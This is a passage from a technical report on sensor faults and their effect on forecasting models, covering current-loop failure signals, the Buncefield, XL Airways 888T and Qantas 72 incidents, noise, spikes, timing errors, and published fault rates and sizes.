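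A mask can recover some of this, since the model may learn that missing readings usually mean heat. But the model will also forecast heat when readings are missing for another reason, such as a router breaking on a cool day. A channel that records the machine's load would help separate the two cases. Without one, the data show only that the machine passed the sensor's limit, not how hot it became.

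Outdoor networks face the same problem. Teh and colleagues mention that strong winds and snow can disturb sensors, and these may be the conditions that a weather or traffic forecast most needs to capture. Deleting readings at random from a clean record tests how well a model forecasts with less data, but not how well it forecasts when the missing hours are the unusual ones.

### Failure signals in a current loop

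Industrial sensors have a long-established way to report their own failure. Many send their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA), with 4 mA for the bottom of the measuring range and 20 mA for the top. For a thermometer with a range of 0 to 100 °C, the receiving software converts the current $I$ into a temperature:

$$T = 100\,\frac{I-4}{16}$$

A broken wire carries 0 mA. A temperature sensor signals even its lowest temperature with 4 mA, so a break is easy to distinguish from a reading of 0 °C.

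Other failures need an agreed signal. According to Instrumentation Tools, manufacturers used different currents to signal them, some 3.75 mA and others 3.6 mA or less. NAMUR, an international association of companies that use automation in the process industries, addressed this in *Standardization of the Signal Level for the Failure Information of Digital Transmitters*, known as NE 43. The limits below come from Analog Devices' *Functional Safety of 4/20mA Networks*.

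| Current | Meaning under NE 43 | Temperature from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6 mA | Failure | Below −2.5 °C |
| 3.6 to 3.8 mA | Margin | −2.5 to −1.25 °C |
| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | Measurement | −1.25 to 103.1 °C |
| 20.5 to 21 mA | Margin | 103.1 to 106.25 °C |
| Above 21 mA | Failure | Above 106.25 °C |

Analog Devices describes the margins as room for diagnostic data, while Test & Measurement Tips describes them as guard bands that separate measurements from failure signals.

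An instrument can signal specific problems this way. Vaisala's *Default mA output value*, part of the manual for an optical instrument, describes a failure current that the user can set, for example to 3.0 or 22 mA. The output goes to that value after a short circuit or the loss of the sensor. When the instrument is measuring concentration, the same happens if the prism is coated or there is no sample. If there is no sample, the instrument may be working properly and the pipe may be empty.

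Software that ignores the convention converts these signals to temperatures, so a broken wire reads as −25 °C and a failure current of 22 mA reads as 112.5 °C. These values are easy to notice, but many programs limit every result to the measuring range. The broken wire then produces a stuck value of 0 °C, and the 22 mA current produces a stuck value of 100 °C. Averaging can hide a failure even better. If five ten-minute readings are 60 °C and the sixth is −25 °C because the wire is broken, the hourly mean is 45.8 °C, which looks like real cooling of the tank.

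The opposite mistake is to discard every out-of-range current as a failure. The instrument supplier ICS Schneider warns that 21 mA from a pressure transmitter may mean the pressure really is above the configured range. Deleting that reading removes a true extreme and introduces informative missingness.

NE 43 covers only failures that the electronics can detect. A float that seizes halfway up a tank produces a steady 12 mA, which is a valid signal.

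### Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. According to *Buncefield*, the report by Britain's regulators for major-accident sites (the COMAH Competent Authority), the level shown in the control room stopped rising at 03:05 the next morning, although the tank continued to fill. By 05:37 petrol was running out of vents in the roof. A cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, none fatally, and the fire lasted five days.

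All three of the tank's high-level alarms used the reading from the stuck gauge, which had frozen below the lowest alarm level, so none could sound. Supervisors relied on alarms to manage the filling, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The maintenance contractor had left the padlock off, apparently believing it was only there to prevent tampering.

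The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. Nobody established why it stuck, and nobody could tell from the defect log how often it did. According to the report, the underlying causes were management failures: poor fault logging, heavy workloads and the lack of a proper system for filling tanks.

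Comparing the level with the incoming flow could have exposed the fault. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, and the rate rose to 900 shortly before the explosion. Even at the lower rate, the pipeline would have delivered about 1,400 cubic metres in two and a half hours. If it all went into Tank 912, the level should have risen by almost a quarter of the tank's height. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed.

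The supervisors could not easily have done this check. They had no access to the flow data for that pipeline, and a tank could receive fuel while supplying road tankers. The level could therefore stay constant without any fault if fuel left as fast as it arrived. An automatic check would also have needed outflow data.

### XL Airways Germany 888T

The Buncefield alarms depended on a single gauge. The Airbus A320 that crashed off Perpignan on 27 November 2008 had three angle-of-attack sensors, but two of them froze at values that agreed with each other.

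The flight was a check before XL Airways Germany returned the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Two investigators from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, explain in *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) that water got into two of the sensors and froze during the cruise. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report, the vanes were heated but the sensor bodies were not, and the sensors froze at 4.2° and 3.7°. James Albright, whose case study reproduces much of the BEA's text, gives the second angle as 3.8°.

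Both angles were normal for cruising flight, so the readings were correct when they froze. The monitoring system gave no warning of the blockage. The one indirect sign was a message to check the aircraft's weight, which appeared because the weight calculated from the angle of attack differed from the take-off weight less the fuel used. The crew did not notice the message.

About forty minutes after the vanes froze, the crew tested the automatic protections against stalling, in which the pilot lets the aircraft slow down until the rising angle of attack makes the computers intervene. The crew improvised the test at 3,000 to 4,000 feet, although Airbus's acceptance manual sets a minimum height of about 10,000 feet. They waited for a protection that the frozen vanes had disabled. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, which showed that the third sensor still worked. The captain applied full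 thrust, but the stabiliser had moved fully nose-up and he did not retrim it by hand. He lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

The comparison between the sensors is clearest from a similar incident in 2014. The BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by the German accident investigators, describes how an A321's flight computers compare each angle with the mean of all three and reject any that differs too much. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass, the computers use only those two. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are frozen at an angle $a$ and the third correctly shows $c$. The mean is $(2a+c)/3$, and the distances from it are

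$$\text{frozen sensors: } \frac{|c-a|}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{working sensor: } \frac{2\,|c-a|}{3}$$

The working sensor is always twice as far from the mean as the frozen ones, so it is the first to be rejected, whatever the threshold. The avionics engineer Peter Lemme, writing on Satcom Guru (2019), interprets the 2008 accident as two failed sensors outvoting a good one. But the vote may have mattered less than that suggests, because under the rule the BFU describes, the computers would have used the two frozen angles even if they had never rejected the third.

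In the 2014 incident, two vanes froze at about 4.5° as the A321 climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The angle at which the protection intervenes falls as the aircraft flies faster, and when it had dropped to 4.2°, the computers unnecessarily pushed the nose down. They rejected the third sensor only about a minute later. The aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute when the captain pulled the sidestick fully back to stop it. The crew eventually fixed the problem by switching off one of the two affected air-data units. In 2008, a stuck value had instead disabled the protection. After the 2014 incident, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the sensor models most susceptible to such blockages, as EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) records.

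Lemme argues that aircraft should test each sensor independently of the others, and proposes checks for a large bias and for an impossibly fast change. Those checks suit the fault on Lion Air 610, but they would have passed both vanes on 888T during the cruise, because an angle of about 4° was correct then and a frozen vane does not change.

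## Noise, spikes and timing errors

A stuck or silent sensor provides no new information about the process. A noisy sensor still does, but its random errors are larger than usual. A spike spoils a single reading, and a timing error puts a reading under the wrong time:

$$\text{noise: } r_t = x_t+\varepsilon_t \qquad \text{spike: } r_{t_0}=x_{t_0}+A \qquad \text{timing error: } r_t = x_{t-\tau}$$

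Here the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_t$ is unusually large for the sensor. The spike at time $t_0$ has size $A$, and $\tau$ is the gap between the recorded and actual measurement times.

### Excess noise

Suppose the heated tank is at a steady 60 °C and its thermometer, whose readings normally have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, gives 60.7, 59.4, 60.1, 61.0, 59.2 and 59.6. The average is exactly 60.0, so a check for bias doesn't detect a fault. But the standard deviation is about 0.7 °C, seven times the usual level.

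Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, in *Sensor Faults* (2010), detect noise by calculating the standard deviation within a window of readings and comparing it with a threshold. The window has to suit the process. If the tank warms steadily by 6 °C in an hour, a perfect thermometer has a standard deviation of 1.7 °C over that hour, more than the noisy one above. Steps between readings are less sensitive to slow changes. For noise that is independent from one reading to the next, with standard deviation $\sigma$,

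$$\text{Var}(r_t-r_{t-1})=\text{Var}(x_t-x_{t-1})+2\sigma^2$$

At one reading a minute, the warming adds a constant 0.1 °C to every step but does not change the variance, so the noise is easy to see.

Jombo and colleagues name poor grounding and electromagnetic interference as sources of noise. A long signal cable can pick up the field of a nearby motor, and a loose contact changes its resistance whenever the machine vibrates. Low supply voltage can also add noise. Sharma and colleagues show an accelerometer whose readings scattered more when its supply fell below 5 volts.

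Interference can appear in the record as a constant offset or a slow wave. Mains hum at 50 Hz completes exactly 50 cycles a second, so a sensor read once a second samples it at the same point in its cycle each time and records a constant offset. If the interval is 1.001 seconds, the hum appears as a slow wave that repeats about every 20 seconds. Averaging six readings reduces independent noise to about 41% of its size, but leaves the offset unchanged and reduces the slow wave only slightly.

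### Single-reading spikes

In this report, a spike is one bad reading, as it is for Sharma and colleagues and in the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues. For example, one humidity sensor in *Sensor Faults* gave a single value about three times as high as the rest. Ni uses "spike" for several readings in a row, and Jombo and colleagues use it for a disturbance that recurs at regular intervals.

A brief short circuit or an error in communication or logging software can cause a spike. Suppose a thermometer sends 60.0 °C as the whole number 600, in tenths of a degree. If interference flips the bit worth 2,048, the receiver decodes 2,648, or 264.8 °C. If it flips the bit worth 1, the error is only 0.1 °C, which is too small to notice.

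Sharma and colleagues detect spikes by checking the rate of change between successive readings. The threshold can be based on physical limits. A 10 kW heater warms 1,000 litres of water by about 0.14 °C a minute, so it cannot cause a rise of 10 °C in one minute. For other quantities the limit is less clear, and a real event can change the readings as abruptly as a fault. For example, a lorry idling beside an air-quality station for ten minutes may affect only one hourly reading.

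The next reading helps to distinguish a spike from a lasting change, because a spike produces a large step up followed by a large step down, whereas a lasting change produces only the first step. However, a live forecast often has to be made before that reading arrives. The next reading also cannot distinguish a spike from a real event that ends within one sampling interval, such as pollution from a passing lorry, because both produce the same pattern in the data. A common filter replaces each reading with the median of itself and its two neighbours, which removes these short events along with the spikes.

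Other channels are more informative for checking whether a spike is real. A second station nearby might record the same pollution, and Jombo and colleagues recommend using redundant sensors and information about the operating context for such checks. But the second station has to be close enough to be affected by the same lorry. If it is a kilometre away, the absence of a spike there is only weak evidence that the first sensor is faulty.

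Sharma and colleagues compared four types of detection method by adding faults to sensor records. One method, a hidden Markov model, learns the usual sequence of sensor states from training data. When the faults were weak, this model found more of the noise but raised more false alarms, while simple rules found more of the spikes. They suggest combining methods according to whether missed faults or false alarms matter more.

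### Timing errors

A reading can be correct and still have the wrong time. How much this matters depends on how fast the process is changing:

$$x_{t-\tau}-x_t\approx-\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

If the tank is warming by 6 °C an hour, a reading stamped five minutes late is 0.5 °C too low for its recorded time. The reading would still be correct if the temperature were steady.

**Unsynchronised clocks** are one cause of timing errors. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 1.7 seconds a day, or about ten minutes a year. Two devices' time stamps can also differ by an hour if only one device switches to summer time. *Process-Driven and Flow-Based Processing of Industrial Sensor Data* explains that synchronisation can itself make time stamps unevenly spaced, because a factory controller's real-time clock is continually adjusted to match other clocks. A controller also has a counter of processor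 cycles, which measures short intervals very accurately. But the counter restarts with the controller, so its values cannot be compared directly with those from another machine.

**Late records** may have correct time stamps. If readings arrive 20 minutes late, a forecast made at noon can use only readings taken up to 11:40. The archive later includes the missing 20 minutes, so testing on the archive gives the model information it would not have had at noon. The delay can also vary between messages, which is called jitter. If the database stamps readings on arrival, jitter makes regular measurements look irregular.

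**A wrong sampling rate** stretches or compresses the record. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every 50 minutes but the software labels the rows as hourly. A daily cycle then spans 28.8 rows instead of 24, and the recorded time gains ten minutes on real time with every row. Windmann and colleagues imitate such errors in their time-stretch and time-compress scenarios.

### One channel an hour late

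Suppose the heated tank warms by 2 °C per hour with the heater on and cools by 1 °C per hour with it off. A model that has learned this rule forecasts the next temperature from the current temperature and the heater setting for the coming hour (1 for on, 0 for off). The heater was off before hour 0.

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature, °C | 60 | 59 | 61 | 63 | 62 | 61 | 63 |
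| Heater setting for the coming hour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heater setting, recorded an hour late | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast for this hour from the late setting | – | 59 | 58 | 63 | 65 | 61 | 60 |

Every forecast is exact with the correct heater record. When the record is late, three of the six forecasts miss by 3 °C, and the mean squared error is 4.5. Although the model describes the tank correctly, it then does worse than the last-value forecaster, which does not use the heater record and has an error of 2.5.

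No check of the heater channel alone would find the fault, because each value is a valid setting and the late row has as many ones and zeros as the correct row. The fault changes the relation between the channels. The correlation between the heater setting and the next change in temperature falls from 1 to 0, and between hours 1 and 2 the tank appears to warm before the heater comes on.

An engineer can look for such a fault by shifting one channel against the other and calculating the correlation at each shift. Here, moving the heater record back by an hour restores the perfect correlation. The method is less reliable when the channels have strong daily rhythms, because a shift of 24 hours may leave the correlation almost unchanged. It also misses an equal delay in both channels, which makes all the data out of date but preserves the relation between them. Retraining the model on the late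 record would stop it from relying on the heater in the wrong way, but the model would still lack the heater setting for the coming hour.

### Lost and late records in factory systems

*Data losses and synchronization according to delay in PLC-based industrial automation systems* (Hijazi, Andó and Pödör, 2024) describes a laboratory test of a small data pipeline. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the type of computer that runs factory machines, counted from 0 to 2,000 at one step a second. The program Node-RED read the count and passed it to four databases. Because the numbers were consecutive, any lost value would leave an obvious gap.

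Each of ten runs lost between 20 and 39 of its 2,001 values. The same values were missing from all four databases, so the loss must have happened before the data reached them. The controller changed its value about every 1.00 seconds, but Node-RED recorded one only about every 1.01 seconds on average. Hijazi and colleagues examined one run in detail and corrected for the delay between the two devices. In that run, Node-RED recorded values at 25.906 and 27.023 seconds after the start and missed the value 26, which appeared and was replaced between those two recordings.

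They estimate the number of missing values from the average intervals of Node-RED and the controller and the length $n$ of the run in seconds:

$$\text{missing values}\approx(T_{\text{Node-RED}}-T_{\text{PLC}})\,n$$

For the detailed run this gives $(1.0146-0.9995)\times1999.69\approx30.2$, and 30 values were missing. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average interval was calculated from the record with the gaps. If 30 of 2,001 values are missing, the remaining 1,970 intervals cover 2,000 seconds, so their average must be about 1.015 seconds. The timing of the individual losses is better evidence for the explanation.

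These losses would be harder to see in a temperature record, because nobody knows which value should come next. If an analyst ignored the time stamps and assumed one row per second, the few lost records would make the sampling rate wrong and place the last reading in the detailed run 30 seconds too early.

The same group ran the system for longer in *Analysis of Time Drift and Real-Time Challenges* (2025). Over 24 hours, 805 values (just under 1%) went missing, and by the end the time stamps were 4.417 seconds late. Twice that day, Node-RED caught up abruptly and gave a value an earlier time stamp than the one before it. Sorting the record by time would have put correct values in the wrong order. In a 14-day test, one value arrived 16 seconds late, although the log showed that the controller was still sending normally.

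These numbers come from one laboratory set-up and are not typical rates for factories. *Real-Time Digital Twin Architecture for Immersive Industrial Automation Training* (2026) reports better timing between a controller and a simulation, with average delays below 15 milliseconds and jitter under 0.5 milliseconds. *Autoencoder-Ensemble-Based Unsupervised Selection of Production-Relevant Variables for Context-Aware Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes factory gateways that lose data under heavy traffic, when software requests too many variables at once and the buffer overflows. Losing an acknowledgement slows production, and losing a command can stop it.

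To show that timing problems occur outside the laboratory, Windmann and colleagues cite Kalappa and colleagues (2006) on poor time stamps, communication delays and jitter in manufacturing data, and Andrade and colleagues (2022) on delayed entries and clock problems in the event logs of industrial control systems. They also cite *The Time Synchronization Problem in data-intense Manufacturing*, by Schmetz and colleagues (2022). They use these papers to justify including timing faults in the benchmark, but not to decide how strong the faults should be. For an hourly forecast, delays of a few seconds hardly matter, but a wrong time zone can be serious.

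### Qantas 72

A delay of about a second can matter a great deal in flight control. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending spikes. Two minutes later the nose dropped suddenly, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in to the ceiling. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

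The false angles of attack came from a single unit, while the other two worked normally. For most quantities, the flight control computers used the median of the three units, which one bad value can't easily disturb. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the aircraft. In a sideslip, both could be wrong in the same way, making the median wrong even if sensor 1 was correct. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with extra protection against spikes.

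If either sensor strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good angle for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise they took a fresh average when the 1.2 seconds were over, without first checking it for a spike and without the usual limit on sudden changes. ATSB investigators and Airbus reconstructed how two short spikes could get through:

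| Time from start of first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |

An angle of 26° would mean that the wing was close to stalling or already stalled, so two automatic functions pushed the nose down. Together they moved the elevators by 10°, and the pilots' sidesticks had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The stall protection, which supplied 4 of the 10 degrees, switches off above 30°. Averaging made the false angle more dangerous in one respect, because it reduced a spike above that limit to a value below it, so the protection stayed on.

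A single spike would not have exposed the weakness, because the computers would have kept using the old angle until the spike was over. The benchmark's spike scenario alters only one reading per channel, so it would also miss this type of filter flaw. When designing the aircraft, Airbus had considered a different danger, in which two sensors fail together with similar values, and judged it extremely improbable. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two frozen sensors gave similar readings on flight 888T, which used the smaller A320.

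The spikes probably began as correct altitude readings mislabelled as angles of attack. The air data unit sent each measurement as a string of binary digits with a label identifying the quantity. The digit worth 32,768 feet in an altitude was worth 45° in an angle of attack, and the digit worth 4,096 feet was worth 5.625°. An altitude of 37,000 feet, decoded as an angle, therefore appeared in the flight recorder as 50.625°. The recorder dropped the remaining 136 feet because it did not store such small digits for an angle.

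The evidence was strongest for the Mach number, where 88% of the spikes matched the altitude at the same moment. It was weaker for the angle of attack, because some spikes kept the same value after the altitude had changed. The unit marked the false angles as valid, and its built-in tests did not check for this type of error. Investigators never found the trigger. They knew of only three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit. Airbus redesigned the filter, and the manufacturer improved the unit's ability to detect such errors.

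## How often faults occur and how large they are

Investigators of the Qantas accident could calculate a failure rate for the air data units because they knew the number of faults and the hours of operation. Most sensors have no such record. The evidence consists of a few studies of recorded data, some lists of fault sizes compiled from other papers, and several percentages whose meaning changed as people repeated them.

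### Four sensor networks

Sharma and colleagues searched four real datasets for spikes, noise and constant values, and measured the share of readings with each fault. They counted a constant value as a fault only if it was far above or below the normal readings. They left out calibration faults.

| Dataset | Size of the record | Spikes | Noise and constant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensorScope weather stations | 64 stations, six months, a reading every 30 seconds | About 0.01% of readings | None found |
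| Intel's Berkeley laboratory | 54 nodes, five weeks, a reading about every 30 seconds | 6 in total | 20–25% of readings |
| Great Duck Island, Maine | 15 nodes, three months, a reading every 5 minutes | About 0.05% of light readings, fewer for humidity and pressure | Two nodes, about 100 readings each |
| Lake Fulmor, California | 9 buoys, one day, a reading every 10 seconds | None found | 15–35% of readings |

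Spikes were rare in every dataset. They made up 0.01% of the SensorScope readings, or one spike per station every three and a half days on average, although some stations had none and the worst had a rate above 0.07%. Noise and constant values affected far more readings because a single failure can last for days. In the Berkeley laboratory, the faulty readings came in one stretch at the end, when the batteries were running down.

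At Lake Fulmor, a defective converter board affected four of the nine buoys, and the 35% figure is for the worst of them. If the range of 15–35% describes those four buoys, the share of faulty readings across all nine was between about 7% and 16%. The record covers only one day, so it is little evidence of how often such boards fail.

In two of the networks, missing readings were a bigger problem than any of these faults, though Sharma and colleagues did not count them as faults. Only about half of the scheduled readings in the Berkeley laboratory reached the base station. On Great Duck Island, each of the 15 nodes lost more than 60% of its readings on at least 18 days. Not every system loses this much; the laboratory pipeline of Hijazi and colleagues lost just under 1% of its values in a day.

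### One record, four fault rates

These percentages depend on how the researchers looked for faults. SensorScope was the only dataset to which Sharma and colleagues could apply all four kinds of detection method. They had no independent record of the faults there, so they first marked the likely spikes by eye and with a simple rule based on the rate of change. They then compared the other methods with those marks. Converted to a million readings, of which about 100 were marked as spikes, their results are:

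| Method | Marked spikes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 35 | Fewer than 100 |
| Estimate from another station | 70 | 100 |
| Seasonal forecast, one reading ahead | 97 | 200 |
| Seasonal forecast, up to one hour ahead | 77 | 30,000 |

The one-reading forecast found nearly every spike, but two-thirds of its alarms were false. Counting every alarm from the one-hour forecast as a fault would give a fault rate of 3%, 300 times the rate from the marks. When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can easily exceed the true fault rate.

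Long faults can cause the opposite error, in which a detector misses faulty readings. In the Berkeley data, the seasonal forecast found 90% of the faulty readings on the first day of the failures but, even at its best setting, missed two-thirds of all faulty readings. The method relies on readings from the day before, so after the first day it was probably comparing faulty readings with other faulty readings. The drift detector that Hansen and colleagues tried on treatment plants had a similar weakness.

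In an earlier version of the study, *On the Prevalence of Sensor Faults in Real-World Deployments*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2007) write that what they call a fault is, strictly speaking, "a visually or statistically anomalous reading". They had confirmed a malfunction in only one case, the converter boards. They believed the other anomalous readings were also faulty because other researchers had found similar patterns, but short real events could have produced some of them.

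These counts omit faults that leave the shape of the curve intact. A station that read two degrees too high for six months would add nothing to the SensorScope figure. Drift is absent from the table because of the choice of faults and methods, so its absence is not evidence that the sensors did not drift.

### The 49% that became a measure of data quality

As an example of high fault rates, Ni gives the often-repeated figure that only 49% of the data collected on a redwood tree in California could be used for meaningful interpretation. Readers might conclude from this that about half of the readings were wrong.

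*A Macroscope in the Redwoods* (Tolle, Polastre and colleagues, 2005) describes how researchers placed 33 sensor nodes in a redwood tree for 44 days. Each node was supposed to record four quantities every five minutes, which would have given about 1.7 million data points in total. They obtained 820,700 of these, a data yield of 49%. The other 51% consists largely of readings that never arrived or were not stored.

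Much of the data loss had little to do with the sensing elements. The gateway that collected the data failed for about a week at the start. Each node kept a local backup log, but most logs filled up on 26 May, more than two weeks before the end, partly because they still contained data from the calibration tests. Nine nodes stopped working during the deployment.

Some readings were also faulty. When a node's battery fell to about 2.4 volts, its temperature readings began to climb far out of the normal range. Tolle and colleagues removed nearly all the outliers by discarding readings taken below 2.4 or above 3 volts. They do not say whether they calculated the 49% before or after this step, so the figure cannot be used to separate missing data from faulty data.

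Ni also quotes a range of 3% to 60% faulty data per sensor for Great Duck Island, where Sharma and colleagues found so few faults. The range appears to refer to the network that Szewczyk, Mainwaring and colleagues described in *An Analysis of a Large Scale Habitat Monitoring Application* (2004). That network had 150 devices, many of them in birds' burrows, whereas Sharma and colleagues analysed 15 weather nodes. Ni does not explain what counted as faulty, and without that definition the range cannot be used as a fault rate.

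Sharma and colleagues mention in their introduction a three-month dataset with faults in close to 20% of its readings, but this figure is best avoided because it doesn't match their results. The only three-month dataset in the results is Great Duck Island, where faults were infrequent. The closest match is the Berkeley laboratory dataset, with faults in 20–25% of readings over five weeks.

Readers can also mistake the number of papers about a fault for how often it occurs. Teh and colleagues selected 57 papers on sensor data quality and recorded which errors each one addressed. Outliers appeared in 32 papers, missing data in 16, bias and drift in 12 each, and noise in 8. They call missing data the second most commonly found error in sensor data, although they counted only how many papers addressed it. In the redwood and on Great Duck Island, missing readings were far more common than spikes.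 Researchers may write more about outliers because outliers are easy to see and simulate.

The review also found that many of the datasets were not public, which makes it hard to check reported fault rates or compare detection methods. Evidence from industry is often limited to examples. Hubauer and colleagues describe a missing week of messages and swapped signals in Siemens turbine data, but two examples are not enough to estimate how often such faults occur.

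### Published fault sizes

Information on the size of faults is even scarcer than information on their frequency. In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, Balaban, Saxena and colleagues compiled the values they could find in the literature to help engineers simulate faults of realistic size.

| Fault | Range | Median | Measured as |
|---|---|---|---|
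| Bias | 1.2–60% | 20% | Change from the nominal value |
| Gain below 1 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.45 | Factor |
| Gain above 1 | 2.5–4.8 | 3.28 | Factor |
| Drift | 6–75% | 29% | Change from the nominal value at the end |
| Noise | 2.5–250% | 20% | Peak-to-peak size relative to the nominal value |
| Intermittent dropout | 2–10 gaps | 8 gaps | Gaps within 20–29% of the record |

The ranges come from a handful of papers about sensors as different as accelerometers and fuel-flow meters. Balaban and colleagues found very few publications that showed actual sensor faults, and they do not give the number of failures behind each range. The medians therefore summarize published faults, which may be quite different from the typical fault in a working plant.

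The gain errors suggest how large that difference could be. None of the gains lies between 0.7 and 2.5, although a slightly worn or badly calibrated sensor would have a gain close to 1. A thermometer with a gain of 1.05 is unlikely to appear as an example in a paper, because the error may go unnoticed.

Calibration tests can reveal these smaller errors. Before taking their nodes to the redwood, Tolle and colleagues put them in a climate chamber and compared the temperature sensors with one another. On average, a sensor differed from the group's mean by 0.35 °C. That is about 2.5% of 14.1 °C, the median temperature later recorded in the tree, which puts it near the bottom of the published range for bias. The comparison covered only new sensors and would miss an error they all shared.

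When a fault is given as a percentage of a nominal value, its size also depends on the unit. Balaban and colleagues used a baseline temperature of 80 °F in their experiment. A 20% bias would be 16 °F, or 8.9 °C. With the same baseline expressed as 26.7 °C, a 20% bias would be only 5.3 °C. The results differ because the two scales have different zero points.

Even with the unit fixed, a fault's size in standardised units depends on both the percentage and how much the process normally varies. To convert a published size, a tester would need to know the nominal value and normal variation of the original process. Windmann and colleagues drew on published magnitudes to set the limits of their scenarios, and these conversions are one reason to treat such limits as approximate.

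Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scaling noise to the data. They added random noise to chlorophyll readings at three levels, which they describe as increases of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times in the standard deviation of the affected readings. The description is ambiguous. If the added noise has half the standard deviation of the readings, the total standard deviation rises by only 12%, because the variances of independent quantities add:

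$$\sqrt{1+0.5^2}\approx1.12$$

If the total itself rises by half, the noise is considerably stronger. Anyone copying the settings has to choose one interpretation and state it.

At the two higher noise levels, three of the four kinds of method found all the noisy readings in the cases where they could be trained. The fourth, seasonal forecasting, did worse, but the team tested it on other data. At the lowest level, when the fault lasted more than six hours, the estimate from another sensor found 23% of the noisy readings and the hidden Markov model found 71%. When the fault lasted only 13 minutes, the estimate from another sensor and the standard-deviation rule found none, and there was too little faulty data to train the Markov model.

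Sharma and colleagues chose the three levels for a test and did not estimate them from field data. They observed that many faults in real datasets were strong. On Great Duck Island, for instance, spikes were often orders of magnitude above the correct value. But the experiment shows that weak faults could have been common in the four networks without anyone finding them.

### Severity and diagnosis on an actuator

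Balaban and colleagues also tested how the size of a sensor fault affects diagnosis. They used recordings from an actuator in which a motor-driven screw pushes against a load. In some recordings, the actuator had a real mechanical defect, either a blocked ball-bearing channel or a damaged screw surface. They later added four sensor faults to other recordings: a bias and a drift in a thermocouple, a gain error in one accelerometer and a complete loss of signal in another.

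A neural network then classified the system as healthy or as having one of the six faults. The team trained 30 such networks on recordings at low load, tested them at about twice that load and averaged the results. The team varied the size of one sensor fault at a time, with biases up to five times the signal's peak-to-peak range, drifts from 0.005 to 0.25 °F per second and gains from 0.1 to 5.

Small faults were the hardest to diagnose. Across all faults, the share that the network detected but could not identify rose to 16% when the drift was slow, 18% when the bias was small and 29% when the gain was close to 1. A small thermocouple bias was easy to mistake for normal operation. It could also be confused with a mechanical defect, because a jammed or damaged screw warms the actuator.

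Each scenario in this experiment lasted three minutes, with the fault present for the second half, so even a "slow" drift had to be fast enough to matter within 90 seconds. The slowest drift was 18 °F an hour. Balaban and colleagues mention that resistance thermometers exposed to high temperatures can drift by several degrees a year, which is tens of thousands of times slower. The results show how well the network recognises a rapid change in temperature readings, but give little idea of how it would handle an ageing thermometer.

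### What a tester would need to know

To choose realistic faults, a tester would need to know how often each combination of type, size, duration and affected sensors occurs. In mathematical terms this is a joint distribution,

$$p(k,a,d,S)$$

where $k$ is the type of fault, $a$ its size, $d$ its duration and $S$ the set of sensors it affects. The tester would also need the rate at which new faults begin. The published figures usually cover one or two of these properties at a time, and separate figures cannot be combined without guessing how they are related.

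**Duration** determines how many forecasts a given share of faulty readings can spoil. Suppose 20% of the readings in a single channel are faulty and a model's input history contains 96 readings. If the faults come in one long block, as in the Berkeley laboratory, slightly more than 20% of the input histories contain a faulty reading, and most of those contain only faulty readings. If the same number of faults are scattered at random, practically every history contains some, but about 80% of the readings in each history are still good.

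A rare fault is more likely to appear in a history that covers more sensors. At the SensorScope rate of 0.01%, a history of 96 readings from one sensor has about a 1% chance of containing a spike. A history of the same length from 862 sensors, the number in the benchmark's traffic data, would contain eight spikes on average.

A fault rate per reading is of little use without the sampling interval. SensorScope recorded 120 readings an hour, so if spikes occur independently, about 1.2% of the hourly averages would include one, reduced to 1/120 of its original size.

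Shared causes of faults are the hardest part to reconstruct from published percentages. Suppose ten sensors are each faulty 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten are faulty at once for one ten-billionth of the time, but if every fault comes from a shared battery going flat, all ten are faulty at once 10% of the time. A model that can replace one bad channel with information from its neighbours would do well in the first case, but in the second it would have no working neighbours to use when a fault occurs.

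The second case has occurred in several real networks. On the Lake Fulmor buoy described by Ni, failing batteries disturbed every temperature sensor. In the Berkeley laboratory, each node had its own battery, but the batteries were of similar age and ran out at about the same time. Sharma and colleagues could not use their method of estimating one sensor from another there, because it assumes that sensors fail independently. They found no such correlation between sensor faults in the other three datasets.

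Missing data can also have shared causes. The gateway failure at the redwood cut off data from the whole network at once. On Great Duck Island, Szewczyk and colleagues found that the reliability of the shared base station and the link to it had the dominant effect on the network's performance over the full deployment. A test that removes readings from each sensor independently would not reproduce these outages, even if it matched the overall share of missing data.

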